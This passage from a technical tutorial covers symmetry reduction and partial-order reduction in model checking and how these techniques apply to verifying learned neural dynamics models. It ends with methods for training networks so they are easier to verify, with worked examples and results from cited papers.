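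Grouping states by orbit doesn't create spurious paths, as other groupings usually do. Suppose s leads to t1, and another member of t1's orbit, t2, leads to u. Some symmetry σ maps t2 to t1. Because σ preserves transitions, t1 leads to σ(u), which is in the same orbit as u. The path from s through t1 to σ(u) therefore exists in the original system. Emerson and Sistla prove this for paths of any length, starting from any member of the first orbit, in *Symmetry and Model Checking* (1996).

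The three-bit network has one such symmetry. Swapping x2 and x3 leaves the rule for x1 unchanged and exchanges the rules for the other two bits. The eight states form six orbits:

| Representative | Other member | Next state | Its representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | – | 000 | 000 |
| 001 | 010 | 010 | 001 |
| 011 | – | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | – | 011 | 011 |
| 101 | 110 | 110 | 101 |
| 111 | – | 111 | 111 |

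A search from 001 finds only 010, which is in the same orbit, so it stops after exploring one state. This proves that the network never reaches 111.

The set of bad states must have the same symmetry, although the set of initial states need not. Suppose the tanks start at a = 0.6 and b = 0.1, and the bad states are those with b above 0.5. The quotient merges this start with the bad state a = 0.1 and b = 0.6, so the checker reports a violation immediately, even though b never rises. The property "neither tank exceeds 0.7" avoids this problem because it treats both tanks alike. For properties that single out a component, Emerson and Sistla label each transition of the quotient with the renaming it involves, so the checker can track which component is which.

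### Computing representatives

An explicit search replaces each new state with a canonical representative, a fixed member of the state's orbit, before looking it up in the table. The search doesn't need to build the orbits in advance. If tanks are interchangeable, the program can find the representative by sorting their levels.

Sorting is not always enough, because components may refer to each other. In an example from Emerson and Sistla, a state variable records whose turn it is, so renaming process 1 to process 2 must also change "turn = 1" to "turn = 2". With many such references, finding the representative may require trying a large share of the n! renamings, and ten processes have 3,628,800. A faster method that sometimes leaves two or three representatives per orbit is still sound, but merges fewer states.

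Merging symmetric states is difficult with decision diagrams because the obvious approach stores the relation "these two states are in the same orbit" as a diagram, which grows exponentially for interchangeable components. Clarke, Enders and Filkorn (1996) studied this difficulty in *Exploiting symmetry in temporal logic model checking* and tested their methods on a cache protocol based on the Futurebus+ standard. Allowing several representatives per orbit makes the diagrams more manageable. Another solution is to rewrite the system to count only how many components are in each local state, which removes the need for the relation.

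The checker also has to know which symmetries exist. Emerson and Sistla point out that finding all of them is as hard as deciding whether two graphs are the same apart from the names of their nodes, a problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm. They instead derive symmetries from the pattern of communication between identical processes. In *Better Verification Through Symmetry*, Ip and Dill (1993) extend the modelling language of their verifier, Murphi, with a data type called a scalarset, whose elements have no order. The language allows only operations on a scalarset that treat all its elements alike, so any model that uses one is guaranteed to be symmetric in those elements.

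### How much merging saves

A system with n interchangeable components has n! renamings, so an orbit has at most n! members and merging reduces the number of states by at most that factor. The reduction comes close to n! only if the components are nearly always in different local states. Ten identical tanks, each with ten level intervals, together have ten billion cells and 92,378 orbits. Merging therefore reduces the count by a factor of about 108,000, well below 10!, because many cells have several tanks at the same level.

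Emerson and Sistla describe the reduction for processes with few local states. If n interchangeable processes have l local states each, merging reduces the number of states from about l^n to about n^l. Twenty processes that can each be idle, waiting or active have 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, combined states but only 231 orbits. The reduction is much smaller for less symmetric arrangements. A ring of 12 components has only 12 rotations and 12 reflections, so merging can reduce the number of states by a factor of at most 24.

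In later tests in Murphi, scalarsets reduced memory use by between 83% and more than 99%, with speedups of 65% to 98%.

### Why reordering hidden neurons doesn't help

Neural networks have a different, well-known kind of symmetry. Reordering the units of a hidden layer, together with their weights, doesn't change what the network computes. A layer of 100 units has 100!, or about 9 × 10^157, such orderings.

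These permutations act on the weights and map every state to itself, so each orbit has one member and there are no states to merge. For example, swapping hidden units p and q of the water-tank network reorders its weights, but the network still predicts the same next levels from the same current levels.

In a recurrent network, the memory values are part of the state, so reordering them changes the state. But the reordered state normally belongs to a network with reordered weights. The reordering is a symmetry of the original network only if it leaves the network's function unchanged, and there is no particular reason to expect this from training.

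### An almost symmetric network

A small change to one weight can cause problems. Suppose training had given the third neuron of the three-bit network a weight of 0.9 for x2 instead of 1. Then x3' is 1 if x1 + 0.9·x2 − x3 ≥ 1. State 010 now gives a sum of 0.9, below the threshold, so it leads to 000 instead of 001. Starting from 001, the network moves to 010 and then to 000.

Let 000 be the bad state. A checker that still merges 001 and 010, with 001 as the representative, computes 010 as the successor of 001 and replaces it with 001. Since 001 is already in the table, the checker stops and reports that 000 is unreachable, although the network reaches it from 001 in two steps. The same checker would have found the violation with 010 as the representative, so the result depends on an arbitrary choice of representative.

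The size of a weight error is a poor predictor of its effect. Raising the weight to 1.1 would have left every transition unchanged, but lowering it to 0.9 changed some because the original sum was exactly at the threshold. If the condition had been "at least 0.5", which is equivalent for whole-number sums, a weight of 0.9 would have changed nothing either. Placing thresholds midway between possible sums is an easy way to make a network of threshold units less sensitive to small weight errors.

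Merging only requires that states in the same orbit always have successors in the same orbit, even if the renaming doesn't carry over exactly from one step to the next. The altered network fails even this weaker test, because 001 and 010 are in the same orbit but their successors, 010 and 000, are not.

### How symmetric trained networks are

A network N is equivariant if N(σ(s)) = σ(N(s)) for every state s and every symmetry σ being considered. If the network also takes an action as input, σ has to apply to the action too. Most measurements of how closely trained networks meet this condition come from image recognition. In 2022, Nate Gruver and colleagues examined hundreds of trained image models and found that larger and more accurate ones tended to be more equivariant. They also found that transformers, which don't have shift symmetry built in, could be closer to it after training than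 convolutional networks, which are designed to have it.

Approximate symmetry is not enough for a proof, and the symmetry may hold mainly on familiar inputs. Aharon Azulay and Yair Weiss found that training on shifted copies of images made networks insensitive to shifts only for images very similar to those in the training set. Good results on test data are therefore weak evidence that merging is safe. Three possible remedies are to build the symmetry into the network, to allow for the error, and to use repetition in the surrounding task.

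### Building the symmetry in

Sharing weights makes a network equivariant by construction. For the three-bit network to respect the swap, the first neuron must weight x2 and x3 equally. The other two neurons must have the same weight for x1, the same weight for their own bit, and the same weight for each other's bit. This leaves five independent weights instead of nine. Lowering the third neuron's weight for x2 to 0.9 then also lowers the second neuron's weight for x3. Both 001 and 010 now lead to 000, and a checker that merges these two states will correctly report 000 as reachable.

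For n interchangeable components, a common design applies the same small network φ to each of them:

s_i' = φ(s_i, ψ(s_1) + … + ψ(s_n))

Each component takes as input its own state and a sum over all components, which doesn't depend on their order. Convolutional layers similarly share weights across positions in an image or a row of cells.

An existing network can also be made symmetric after training. For a single swap σ, the average

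M(s) = [N(s) + σ(N(σ(s)))] / 2

is exactly equivariant. If the trained tank model is a' = 0.901a and b' = 0.899b, the average gives 0.9 for both. However, M contains two copies of the network, and averaging over all renamings of ten tanks would take 3,628,800. A cheaper alternative runs the network only on the representative and then reverses the renaming. This needs one copy, but the prediction can jump where the representative changes, for example where two tanks have equal levels, and the verifier has to handle those cases separately.

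Rounding can break a symmetry that holds in exact arithmetic, because swapping two inputs may change the order in which floating-point numbers are added. Integer arithmetic avoids this problem as long as nothing overflows.

Weight sharing also makes the model treat the components alike even if the real ones differ. If one tank leaks faster than the other, a symmetric network will predict a leak rate between the two, and a proof about the network may not hold for the real tanks.

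### Allowing for a proved error

An approximate symmetry is usable if a verifier can bound its error. Let N be the learned model and σ a renaming of variables, and suppose the verifier proves that N(σ(s)) and σ(N(s)) differ by at most ε in each variable for every state s. The checker can then explore only representatives if it widens every predicted state or box by ε in each direction. If r represents a state s = σ(r), then N(s) is within ε of σ(N(r)). Swapping variables doesn't change distances, so undoing the renaming turns N(s) into a state within ε of N(r). The widened set therefore contains a symmetric copy of N(s), which makes the method a sound abstraction.

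Proving the bound ε takes a single-step query with two copies of the network, one for each of two related inputs. For the tank model a' = 0.901a and b' = 0.899b, with levels between 0 and 1, ε is 0.002.

The allowance accumulates with each step. If the network can stretch distances by a factor L per step, the extra width after k steps is up to

ε · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1))

With ε = 0.002 and L = 0.9, this never exceeds 0.02. With L = 1.2, it reaches 0.37 after 20 steps, more than a third of the tank's height. The method therefore suits models that shrink differences. It also suits inductive invariants, because checking them takes only one step. For the invariant "both levels are at most 0.7", the highest next level becomes 0.6307 + 0.002 = 0.6327, still well below 0.7.

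Allowing for error works badly on bits, where the smallest possible error is one whole bit. In the altered three-bit network, 001 and 010 have successors that differ by one bit after renaming. Allowing for a one-bit error makes 110 a possible successor of 001. The representative of 110 is 101, whose successor is 110. Because 111 is one bit away from 110, the checker wrongly reports 111 as reachable.

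### Symmetry in the task around the network

A vehicle on a long route makes many similar movements, so a checker can save work by treating similar stretches as one. *SceneChecker* (Sibai, Li and Mitra, 2020) applies this to cars and quadrotors that follow plans with up to 520 straight segments past obstacles. It uses an existing reachability program to compute where the vehicle can go along a segment.

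SceneChecker moves and turns the coordinates of each segment so that the segment ends at the origin and lies along the horizontal axis. Segments of equal length then coincide, and the tool merges them. It moves and turns each segment's nearby obstacles in the same way, so the merged segment has the obstacles of all the originals around it. If the vehicle avoids them all, the original plan is safe. Otherwise, the tool splits the original segments into two groups and tries again, as in the general refinement loop.

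In one experiment, the quadrotor's controller was a trained network with two hidden layers of 20 units, while known equations described the motion. The reachability program was DryVR, and the table gives the total times in minutes:

| Segments in plan | DryVR alone | SceneChecker, no merging | Merging shifted segments | Merging shifted and rotated segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 5 | 11 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
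| 458 | 46 | 132 | 16.7 | 14.0 |
| 520 | 55 | 73 | 5.3 | 8.1 |

On the longest plan, SceneChecker ran more than 13 times faster with merging than without it, and more than 10 times faster than DryVR alone. On the other two plans, it was at most about three times faster than DryVR. The tool's highest reported speedup, about 20 times, was for a car with a conventional controller.

Allowing more types of symmetry didn't always help. With both rotations and shifts, the tool merged the 520-segment plan into a single segment, but that segment had so many obstacles around it that the tool had to split it six times. With shifts alone, it merged the plan into seven segments and didn't have to split any of them.

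The trained controller was symmetric under shifts because its inputs were the quadrotor's position and velocity relative to those of the planned path, but it was not symmetric under rotation. Sibai and colleagues added rotation symmetry with a wrapper that rotates the state into standard coordinates, runs the network and rotates the output back. The results with rotations therefore apply only to the wrapped controller.

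Users supply the symmetries, and SceneChecker doesn't check them, so an incorrect one could make the tool report an unsafe plan as safe, as in the three-bit example. Sibai and colleagues checked theirs by hand and suggest checking by sampling when a system's equations are unknown. They leave support for imperfect symmetries to future work. The neural results also depend on DryVR, whose guarantee holds only with high probability because it estimates from simulations how quickly neighbouring paths spread apart.

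A neural dynamics model could have the same shift symmetry if its inputs were relative positions and its output were the change in position. Merging segments would then apply to the learned motion as well as the controller.

### Reusing and transforming reachable sets

SceneChecker grew out of CacheReach, a tool from *Multi-Agent Safety Verification using Symmetry Transformations* (Sibai, Mokhlesi and colleagues, 2019). CacheReach stored each reachable set, then shifted and rotated it whenever another vehicle or segment needed a similar one. This cut computation time by up to 66%. Merging the segments before the analysis, as SceneChecker does, worked better. SceneChecker was more than 30 times faster than CacheReach on one car route, and CacheReach failed to prove that two safe routes were safe, probably because reusing stored sets made them too large.

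Sibai and Mitra (2020) developed the theory in *Symmetry Abstractions for Hybrid Systems and their Applications* and showed that merging can prove safety for unlimited time. A vehicle on an endless road keeps reaching new positions, so its reachable set never stops growing. If positions are measured relative to the next waypoint, they can recur, which allows the search to finish.

Relative coordinates can also remove state variables. Two cars on a plane have six variables, two position coordinates and a heading for each car. If only collisions matter and the cars move the same way everywhere, three relative variables are enough. With 30 intervals per variable, this reduces the number of cells from 729 million to 27,000.

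### Designing controllers with symmetry

Recent work also uses symmetry to construct safe controllers. In *Symmetry-based Abstraction Algorithm for Accelerating Symbolic Control Synthesis*, Sibai, Huriot and colleagues (2024) computed how a model ship could dock without hitting obstacles. They divided its positions and headings into cells and looked for a suitable command for each cell among 729 options. Because the ship moves the same way everywhere, the program computed the reachable sets from a single starting state and transformed them for the other cells. It also grouped cells with similar surroundings and first tried commands that had worked elsewhere in the group.

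The complete method was 1.5 to 1.7 times faster than the standard one. On the finest grid, the time fell from 39,260 to 22,989 seconds. The gain is modest because the program still processes every cell. The grouping only affects the order of the search, so a bad grouping wastes time without making the controller unsafe. An approximate symmetry of a learned model could therefore be used safely for grouping, but transforming reachable sets requires an exact symmetry or a proved error bound.

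Symmetry saved far more in *Leveraging Equivariances and Symmetries in the Control Barrier Function Synthesis* (Wiltz and Dimarogonas, 2025). A control barrier function assigns a number to each state so that a suitable controller can keep the system among the states with non-negative values. That set is the counterpart of an inductive invariant for a system whose actions can be chosen. Computing each value requires solving an optimization problem, but states that differ only by a rotation around a circular obstacle have the same value. For a simple vehicle model, computing 903 of the 152,561 values directly and deriving the rest took three minutes instead of five hours.

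They also handle an asymmetric obstacle by moving a partly computed function along its edge. Both this work and the ship controller use known equations of motion, so neither shows how well the methods work on a learned model.

### Testing a network for symmetry

The physical system suggests which symmetries to test, such as swapping identical parts, mirroring or shifting. To test one, the user can run the network on random states and their transformed copies and record the largest difference between the outputs, after allowing for the transformation. This can refute a symmetry but can't prove it. If the symmetry fails on only one state in a million, 10,000 random samples have about a 1% chance of including such a state. A solver can decide whether the symmetry holds by searching for a state where the two outputs differ by more than rounding error, or by more than a chosen ε. If this search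 is too hard, the network probably needs an architecture that guarantees the symmetry.

Before doing any of this, the user can estimate the saving by simulating paths from the initial states, putting every visited state into its cell, and counting the distinct cells before and after replacing them with representatives. If the two counts are nearly equal, merging won't help even if the symmetry is exact. This happens if one tank always starts nearly full and the other nearly empty, because the mirrored states never occur.

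During a merged search, the checker can also run the network on a random sample of the states it replaced with representatives. It then checks that the successors of each sampled state have the same representatives as the successors of the state that replaced it. If the symmetry is claimed to be exact, a single mismatch means that the symmetry is false or the encoding has a bug, and any proof that relied on the merging is invalid.

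## Skipping redundant orders of actions

Partial-order reduction skips paths that differ only in the order of their actions, whereas symmetry reduction merges states that differ only by a renaming. If two computers each write a file to their own disk, the result is the same whichever goes first, so a checker needs to explore only one order. Partial-order reduction works well on programs made of many processes. A single neural dynamics model updates all its variables at once, so it has no orders to skip, but the technique may help when several agents take turns or when a model accepts different actions.

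### Interleaving

Model checkers usually interleave concurrent processes, which means that only one process acts at a time and the model includes every possible order of their actions. An action is enabled in a state if it can happen there. Two actions are independent if, wherever both are enabled, neither disables the other and both orders lead to the same state.

If n processes each take one action and all the actions are independent, the n! possible orders all end in the same state. The state at any point depends only on which actions have already happened, so there are 2^n states in total. For ten processes, there are 3,628,800 orders and 1,024 states, but a single order passes through only 11 states. An explicit search with a table of visited states would explore all 1,024, and a method that follows paths one by one could repeat the same work millions of times.

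### Ample sets

In each state, the checker can select some of the enabled actions, called an ample set, and ignore the others until later. Katoen (2012), in *Partial-Order Reduction*, gives four conditions that make this safe:

- **Nonemptiness:** if any action is enabled, the ample set contains at least one.
- **Dependency:** on every path of the full system from the current state, an action that depends on one in the ample set can happen only after some action in the ample set has happened.
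- **Visibility:** if the ample set leaves out an enabled action, the actions in it must never change whether a state is bad.
- **Cycle:** if an action is enabled somewhere on a cycle of the reduced system, it must be in the ample set of some state on that cycle.

Without the nonemptiness condition, the checker could select no actions in the initial state, stop there and report that the system is safe. An example with a pump and a valve shows why the other three conditions are necessary.

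Suppose the valve starts open. One process can close it, and another can start the pump. A flood can happen if the pump is running while the valve is open. Closing the valve and starting the pump are independent, but a search that explores only closing first misses the flood, because the valve is always shut by the time the pump starts. The dependency condition rules out this choice because closing the valve disables the flood, and the flood can happen before the valve closes.

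Now suppose the valve starts closed, one process can open it, and the bad state is a pump running against a closed valve. Opening the valve and starting the pump lead to the same final state in either order, but the system passes through the bad state only if the pump starts first. Opening the valve can turn this bad state into a good one, so under the visibility condition the checker can't explore that action alone.

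Suppose a warning light blinks forever and the tank can overflow at any time. Blinking is independent of overflowing and never changes whether a state is bad. Without the cycle condition, the checker could therefore select only the blinking in every state, go round the loop once, find no new states and stop without ever trying the overflow.

Strejček's *Partial Order Reduction* describes a simple way to satisfy the cycle condition in a depth-first search. If a selected action would lead back to a state on the current search path, the checker explores all the enabled actions instead. The dependency condition is much harder to check exactly, which can take as much work as solving the original reachability problem. Checkers therefore err on the side of caution and treat two actions as dependent if they belong to the same process or share a variable that at least one of them changes. This may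 miss some savings but can't make the result wrong.

### Related methods and measured savings

Antti Valmari's stubborn sets and Patrice Godefroid's persistent sets work in a similar way. A set of actions is persistent if nothing the system can do outside the set interacts with the actions in it. Stubborn sets require only that a selected action can move to the front of the sequences that can actually occur from the current state, so they don't need a fixed list of independent pairs and can sometimes be smaller. This looser requirement also caused a subtle error that ample and persistent sets don't have. *A Detailed Account of The Inconsistent Labelling Problem of Stutter-Preserving Partial-Order Reduction* (2020) describes cases where stubborn sets failed to preserve the properties they were supposed to, and corrects this with a stricter condition.

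SPIN, a widely used model checker for protocols and concurrent software, uses ample sets. Katoen lists the following savings from partial-order reduction on four systems:

| System | States before | States after | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sieve | 10,878 | 157 | 21 times |
| Data transfer protocol | 251,049 | 16,459 | 22 times |
| Cache protocol | 164,258 | 29,796 | 9 times |
| File transfer protocol | 514,188 | 125,595 | 7 times |

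The savings vary widely between systems. Strejček puts the reduced system at 3% to 99% of its original size, and the figure for the sieve is even lower, at 1.4%.

### Finding conflicts while the program runs

Before a program runs, it's often impossible to tell which actions will share a variable. *Dynamic Partial-Order Reduction for Model Checking Software* (Flanagan and Godefroid, 2005) gives the example of threads that store messages in a shared table, at positions computed from the messages. The threads may never use the same position, but an analysis of the program text has to assume that they might.

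The method runs the program to the end in an arbitrary order and records which thread used which variable. It then looks for races, which are pairs of dependent steps by different threads that could have happened in the other order. For each race, it goes back to the point just before the earlier step and tries the other order. It repeats this on every new run until no races are left to reverse.

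For example, suppose one thread sets x to 1 and then to 2, while another sets y to 1 and then x to 3. These four steps have six possible orders. The first run might complete the first thread before starting the second, so x = 3 comes last. Reversing races then produces a run with x = 3 between the other two changes to x, and another with x = 3 before both. These three runs cover all six orders, because the position of y = 1 makes no difference.

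In the table example, each thread stored four messages. With 11 threads there are about 1.7 × 10^39 orders, but one run was enough because the threads never used the same position. One run was also enough for up to 13 threads on a second program, modelled on a file system. On both programs, the searches grew rapidly for methods that analyzed the program text in advance. However, the dynamic method assumes that every run ends, and its arbitrary first choice can lead to more work than a well-chosen ample set.

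The original algorithm can also start a run and detect partway through that it is equivalent to an earlier one. *Optimal Dynamic Partial Order Reduction* (Abdulla, Aronis and colleagues, 2014) presented the first version that never does this. In one example, one thread writes x and two other threads each read an unrelated variable and then x. The three uses of x have six orders but only four outcomes, since it doesn't matter which of two consecutive reads comes first. If the first run starts with the writer, methods based on persistent sets explore at least five runs, while the new version explores exactly four. It stores the opening steps of each planned run, so that the run can't turn out to be equivalent to an earlier one.

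In the worst case, these stored openings take exponential memory. *Parsimonious Optimal Dynamic Partial Order Reduction* (Abdulla, Atig and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by exploring each reversed race immediately, which keeps memory use polynomial. Other methods put more runs in the same group, for example by ignoring the order of two writes if no thread reads the value in between. *Quantifying the Advantage of Coarser DPOR* (2026) examines how much these coarser groupings save.

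### Why a single dynamics model has nothing to reduce

A neural dynamics model without actions has exactly one successor for each state. An ample set must contain at least one enabled action, and each state has only one, so the reduced system is the same as the original. Clocked circuits, such as the pipelines that Burch and colleagues checked with decision diagrams, also update all their registers together. Katoen and Strejček both recommend the technique for asynchronous systems, whose parts act at different times.

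Splitting the update into smaller steps doesn't create independence. Suppose the neurons of the three-bit network update one at a time, each using the latest values of the others. For every pair of neurons, there is a state from which the two orders give different results:

| Neurons | Starting state | Lower-numbered neuron first | Higher-numbered neuron first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 001 | 011 | 111 |
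| 1 and 3 | 011 | 111 | 010 |
| 2 and 3 | 001 | 010 | 000 |

For example, updating neuron 2 in state 001 gives 011, and then updating neuron 3 gives 010. Updating neuron 3 first gives 000, and then updating neuron 2 changes nothing. The table also shows that updating one neuron at a time produces a different system, since it can reach 111 from 001 and the original network never does.

The hidden units in a layer don't depend on each other's outputs, so a program can compute them in any order. But treating each of 100 hidden units as a separate action would create up to 2^100 intermediate states, and partial-order reduction would only remove states that this encoding added. It's simpler to treat the whole layer as one step.

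### Several agents or discrete actions

If several agents take turns and each has its own dynamics model that reads and changes only that agent's state, their moves are exactly independent. Training errors can't break this independence, because it depends only on which state each model can read and change. A single network that predicts all the agents together doesn't guarantee independence, because one agent's move may slightly change the others' predicted states.

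If every action is always available, a simple rule lets a bounded search skip redundant orders of independent actions. The user numbers the actions and forbids taking an action directly after a higher-numbered one that is independent of it. Every reachable state stays reachable in the same number of steps. With three independent actions and ten steps, this leaves 66 sequences instead of 59,049.

*Formal Analysis of Networked PLC Controllers Interacting with Physical Environments* (Lee and Bae, 2025) applies partial-order reduction to industrial controllers connected to a physical plant. In the main example, two controllers run pumps that move water between two tanks. Most steps of each controller's program affect only its own memory, so the checker needs to consider different orders only for steps that send or receive messages. The paper's tool was about ten times faster than SpaceEx, an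 established tool for systems that combine programs with continuous motion. A learned model could replace the plant's known equations as a shared step in which time passes.

Even with many agents, the saving may be too small. Jamroga and Kim (2023), in *Practical Model Reductions for Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that lossless reductions usually leave models of such systems too large to check. Their model of a postal vote has 31 states with one voter and 5.1 million with five, and with six the checker ran out of memory. They instead remove variables from the model. This reduced the five-voter model to 42,100 states, but it can cause spurious counterexamples.

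A model that takes a discrete action as input has another problem, because time passes during each action. Suppose the user can fill either of two water tanks, and both lose a tenth of their water per step. Filling tank a gives a' = 0.9a + 0.1 and b' = 0.9b, and filling tank b gives a' = 0.9a and b' = 0.9b + 0.1. If the user fills a and then b, tank a ends at 0.81a + 0.09. In the other order, it ends at 0.81a + 0.1, because the added water hasn't had time to leak. The order changes each tank's final level by 0.01, so the two actions aren't independent even in the true system, although they fill different tanks.

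### Approximately independent actions

Fan, Huang and Mitra (2016), in *Approximate Partial Order Reduction*, deal with actions whose order matters only slightly. They divide the state into a discrete part, such as whether a heater is on, and a continuous part, such as the temperature. Two actions a and b are ε-independent if, from every state s, both orders give the same discrete part and continuous parts that satisfy

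‖ab(s) − ba(s)‖ ≤ ε

Here ab(s) is the state reached from s by taking a and then b. With ε = 0, both orders lead to exactly the same state. The two filling actions are ε-independent for ε = 0.01, where the distance between the two resulting states is the largest difference in any variable.

The definition doesn't require that both orders are possible. Swapping two actions may slightly change the state and so disable a later action. The algorithm therefore follows one representative sequence and surrounds its state with a region large enough to cover all equivalent sequences. It then tries every action enabled anywhere in that region, so the resulting abstraction is sound.

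One example is a consensus protocol, in which three processes adjust three shared numbers until they nearly agree. In each round, every process multiplies the list of numbers by its own matrix once, and the processes can act in any order. The numbers start between −4 and 4, so the length of the list as a vector is at most 4√3, and no process can increase it. For processes i and j, the difference between the two orders is therefore at most

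‖A_i·A_j − A_j·A_i‖ · 4√3

This comes to 0.1 for processes 0 and 1, 0.07 for processes 0 and 2, and 0.17 for processes 1 and 2. With ε = 0.1, process 0 can swap places with either of the others, but processes 1 and 2 can't swap. The six orders in each round then form two groups. Fan and colleagues report that three rounds needed two sequences instead of 216. Two groups per round should give eight, which is still a large reduction.

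The other examples are lines of cars that keep a safe distance and a building with three heated rooms. The comparison times in the last column are for exploring every sequence from a single starting state, whereas the method covers a whole region of starting states.

| System | Possible sequences | ε | Sequences explored | Time | Time for all sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars, 10 steps | about 3.5 billion | 0.282 | at most 43,758 | 5.1 ms | 2.9 s |
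| Four cars, 10 steps | about 1.2 × 10^19 | 0.282 | 7,986 | 62.3 ms | 6.2 s |
| Three rooms, 8 rounds | about 1.7 million | 0.6 | 1 | 1 ms | 434 s |

Fan and colleagues say that the method usually reduces the number of sequences by a factor of order n! over n steps. This requires n different actions that are all approximately independent of each other. In the heating example, each round has three decisions, one per room, about whether to switch the heater. These can be made in any order, and then time passes. The passing of time isn't independent of the decisions, so the factor is 3! per round, or 6^8 over eight rounds.

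The sequence counts also leave out partial sequences. The algorithm covers the reachable states after every step, so within a round it has to keep one partial sequence for each set of rooms that have already decided. It therefore avoids the n! orders but not the 2^n intermediate states. The method helps less if the checker already divides the state space into cells, because sequences that end in the same cell merge anyway.

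### How the error accumulates

The difference caused by a swap accumulates like the error of an approximate symmetry, but here the sum applies each time the sequence gains an action. Suppose each action stretches distances by a factor of at most L. If r is the radius of the region after t steps and the next action could move all the way to the front, the new radius is

L·r + ε · (1 + L + … + L^(t−1))

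If L = 1, the radius after n steps is ε·n(n − 1)/2, or one ε for every pair of actions, so it reaches 190ε after 20 steps. If L is below 1, the radius levels off at ε/(1 − L)², which is 5.4ε for the consensus protocol and 100ε for the tanks. If L is above 1, the radius grows exponentially.

Adding the filling actions to the trained tank model gives a' = 0.901a + 0.002b and b' = 0.899b, plus 0.1 for whichever tank the user fills. The difference between the two orders rises from 0.01 to 0.0101, so the training error hardly affects it. The two actions form 1,024 sequences over ten steps, which the method sorts into 11 groups by how often each action occurs. For the group with five fills of each tank, the radius reaches about 0.17 when starting from the sequence that fills a five times and then b five times.

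Filling a before b instead of after it changes the final levels by about 0.17, because water added earlier has more time to leak out. Nearly all of the region's size comes from this difference, so a better bound wouldn't make the region much smaller. If an error of 0.17 is too large for the proof, the user has to group fewer sequences, for example by allowing swaps only within blocks of three or four steps.

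### Bounding the difference with a network verifier

The examples of Fan and colleagues use known equations, but their recipe also suits a learned model N(s, a) with a discrete action a. The user first finds a region that no action leaves, which is an inductive invariant for the model with all its actions. The next step is to build a larger network that computes

D(s) = N(N(s, a), b) − N(N(s, b), a)

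This network contains four copies of N, two for each order. The actions are fixed inputs, so only the state varies. A verifier checks whether any state in the region makes an output of D larger than ε or smaller than −ε. If none does, and any discrete part of the state matches exactly, a and b are ε-independent throughout the region. A binary search finds the smallest ε for which the verifier can prove this. The user also needs an upper bound on L for each action to work out how the error accumulates.

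The verifier has to analyze both orders together, using linear bounds instead of intervals, for the same reason as in the grid of cells. For the true tanks, subtracting separate intervals for the two orders gives a difference of up to 0.82, although the real difference is always 0.01. In a ReLU network, the two orders may activate different units, so even linear bounds cancel less completely, and the verifier may need to split many units.

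The number of pairs is usually manageable, since ten actions form only 45. As with symmetries, a test on random states should come first. The largest difference it finds between the two orders of a pair is a lower bound on ε, which the user can put into the formula for the radius with the planned number of steps. If the resulting radius is larger than the distance between typical simulated paths and the nearest bad state, the proof will almost certainly fail, and an exact bound is not worth computing.

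## Training the network so that the techniques apply

If a network fails the tests for the structure that a technique needs, the user can retrain it or replace it with one that passes. Most measurements of how much this helps come from image classifiers, where the verifier proves that no small change to an image alters its label. Far fewer researchers have tried this on learned dynamics models. The three main results there concern planning, the size of reachable sets and compression, and none of them measures how much faster a safety proof becomes.

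### Limiting how many inputs each neuron reads

The usual way to remove connections is to add a penalty to the training error, proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. Training then shrinks the weights that contribute little, and the user sets the smallest ones to zero. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) tested the effect on a network that classifies handwritten digits. They used a mixed-integer solver to try to prove that changing every pixel's brightness by up to a tenth of the full range couldn't change the network's answer. Each row of the table adds one measure to those above it.

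| Training | Accuracy | Images proved robust | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| On deliberately altered images | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 s |
| Penalty on weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22.0 s |
| Smallest weights set to zero | 98.99% | 89.13% | 11.7 s |
| Rarely switching ReLUs removed | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 s |

The solver had an hour per image for the first row and two minutes for the others, so the times exaggerate the first gain. But even with a thirtieth of the time, it proved more than four times as many images robust. The last measure replaces a ReLU with zero if fewer than a tenth of the training images activate it, and with a plain weighted sum if more than nine tenths do. Together, the three measures lower accuracy by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

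A solver for linear constraints benefits from any missing connection, because it has fewer terms to handle. Decision diagrams and cone-of-influence reduction depend on which connections remain, so removing them at random does little good. For these techniques, it is better to set the wiring before training so that each output reads only nearby variables, as in the convolutional network with 256 inputs that Shi and colleagues compiled. If distant parts of the real system affect each other, the prediction error will stay high however long the training runs, which is a useful sign that the wiring is too restrictive. For symmetry reduction, equivariant architectures restrict the weights in a similar way.

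### Penalizing ReLUs that can switch

Fewer undecided ReLUs mean fewer case splits for the verifier. If l and u are the lower and upper bounds on a ReLU's input in the region of interest, l·u is negative exactly when the ReLU is undecided. Xiao and colleagues added the penalty

−tanh(1 + l·u)

for each ReLU, where tanh is a smooth curve that rises from −1 to 1. The penalty is close to 1 if the bounds lie far apart on opposite sides of zero, and close to −1 if they lie well away from zero on the same side. Training therefore pushes both bounds to one side. The bounds come from interval arithmetic, which is fast enough to repeat throughout training and never overlooks an undecided ReLU.

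On handwritten digits, a strong penalty cut the number of undecided ReLUs by 84% and made checking 65 times faster, but lowered accuracy by one percentage point. Weaker penalties made checking 4 to 13 times faster and lowered accuracy by less than half a point. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, checking became only 1.6 to 3.7 times faster, and accuracy fell further, from 64.64% to 61.12% for the smaller of two allowed changes and from 50.69% to 40.45% for the larger. For the larger change, the share of images proved robust still rose from 7.09% to 20.27%, mainly because the solver ran out of time less often.

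A later method, from Liu, Zhao and colleagues' *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024), avoids computing bounds during training. It searches for a slightly altered copy of each training image that changes the hidden layers' responses as much as possible, then trains the network to respond alike to both images. They compared the methods on a digit network with 1.9 million parameters, using the verifier α,β-CROWN with two minutes per image. With pixel changes of up to a fifth of the brightness range, the verifier proved 46.3% of the cases for the new method and 1.5% for the older penalty, with accuracies of 99.0% and 99.3% respectively. Combining both methods raised the proved share to 88.5%, with an accuracy of 98.8%. When the allowed change rose to three tenths, the verifier proved no cases for either method alone, even though more than half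 the neurons were decided under the new one.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) also includes image classifiers that share one architecture but were trained with three different methods, two of which are meant to make checking easier. The classifiers must be checked within a short time limit.

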